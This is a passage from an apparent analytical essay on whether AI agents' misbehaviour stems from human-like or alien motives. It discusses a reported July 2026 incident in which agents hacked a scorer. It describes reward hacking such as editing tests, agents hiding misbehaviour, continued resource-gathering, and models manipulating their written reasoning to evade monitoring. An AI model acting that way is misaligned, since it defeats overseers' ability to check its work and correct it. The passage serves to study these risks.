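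The evidence on this second prediction is mixed so far. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, though this is OpenAI's assessment of its own product. Cotra points out that six months earlier, the typical reward hack was a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. She thinks the break-in was more than halfway from that kind of hack to an AI takeover, and fears that future agents will hide their misbehaviour too well to give another clear warning. If misbehaviour continues to grow faster than developers can correct it, Barnett and colleagues will have been wrong about safety, even if the AIs' motives are all recognizably human.

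To learn whether the motives are human, researchers could repeat the conditions of July in a sealed environment, convince some agents that their scores were final, and watch what they did next. Agents that wanted only to pass should lose interest in the scorer. Any that kept gathering resources would seem to have some further goal, which researchers could then try to identify.

The strongest evidence against human-like drives would be an AI that repeatedly gave up reward and approval for something no person wants and no instruction mentions. It would have to do this under many different prompts, to rule out role-play. One well-documented case would be stronger evidence than the six on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, because neither a desire to finish the task nor imitation of a human character would explain it.

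Evidence against alien drives is harder to specify, because Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models may not apply to a superintelligence at all. But they also claim that engineers can't predict which preferences training will produce. If developers wrote down, before training each new model, how it would behave with real power and no supervision, and were right for several generations of increasingly capable systems, that would be strong evidence against this claim. Repeated failed predictions would support it, especially if the errors had nothing in common.

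Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for strange long-term aims. Carlsmith observed in 2025 that no one had found a model reasoning that its favourite world would be worthless to humans, so it should scheme to take over. The July 2026 transcripts add similar evidence, because the agents wrote freely about cheating and might also have mentioned other aims if they had any. However, Pachocki warns that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing it down. Finding no alien aims in the written reasoning of later models will therefore be weaker evidence that they have none.
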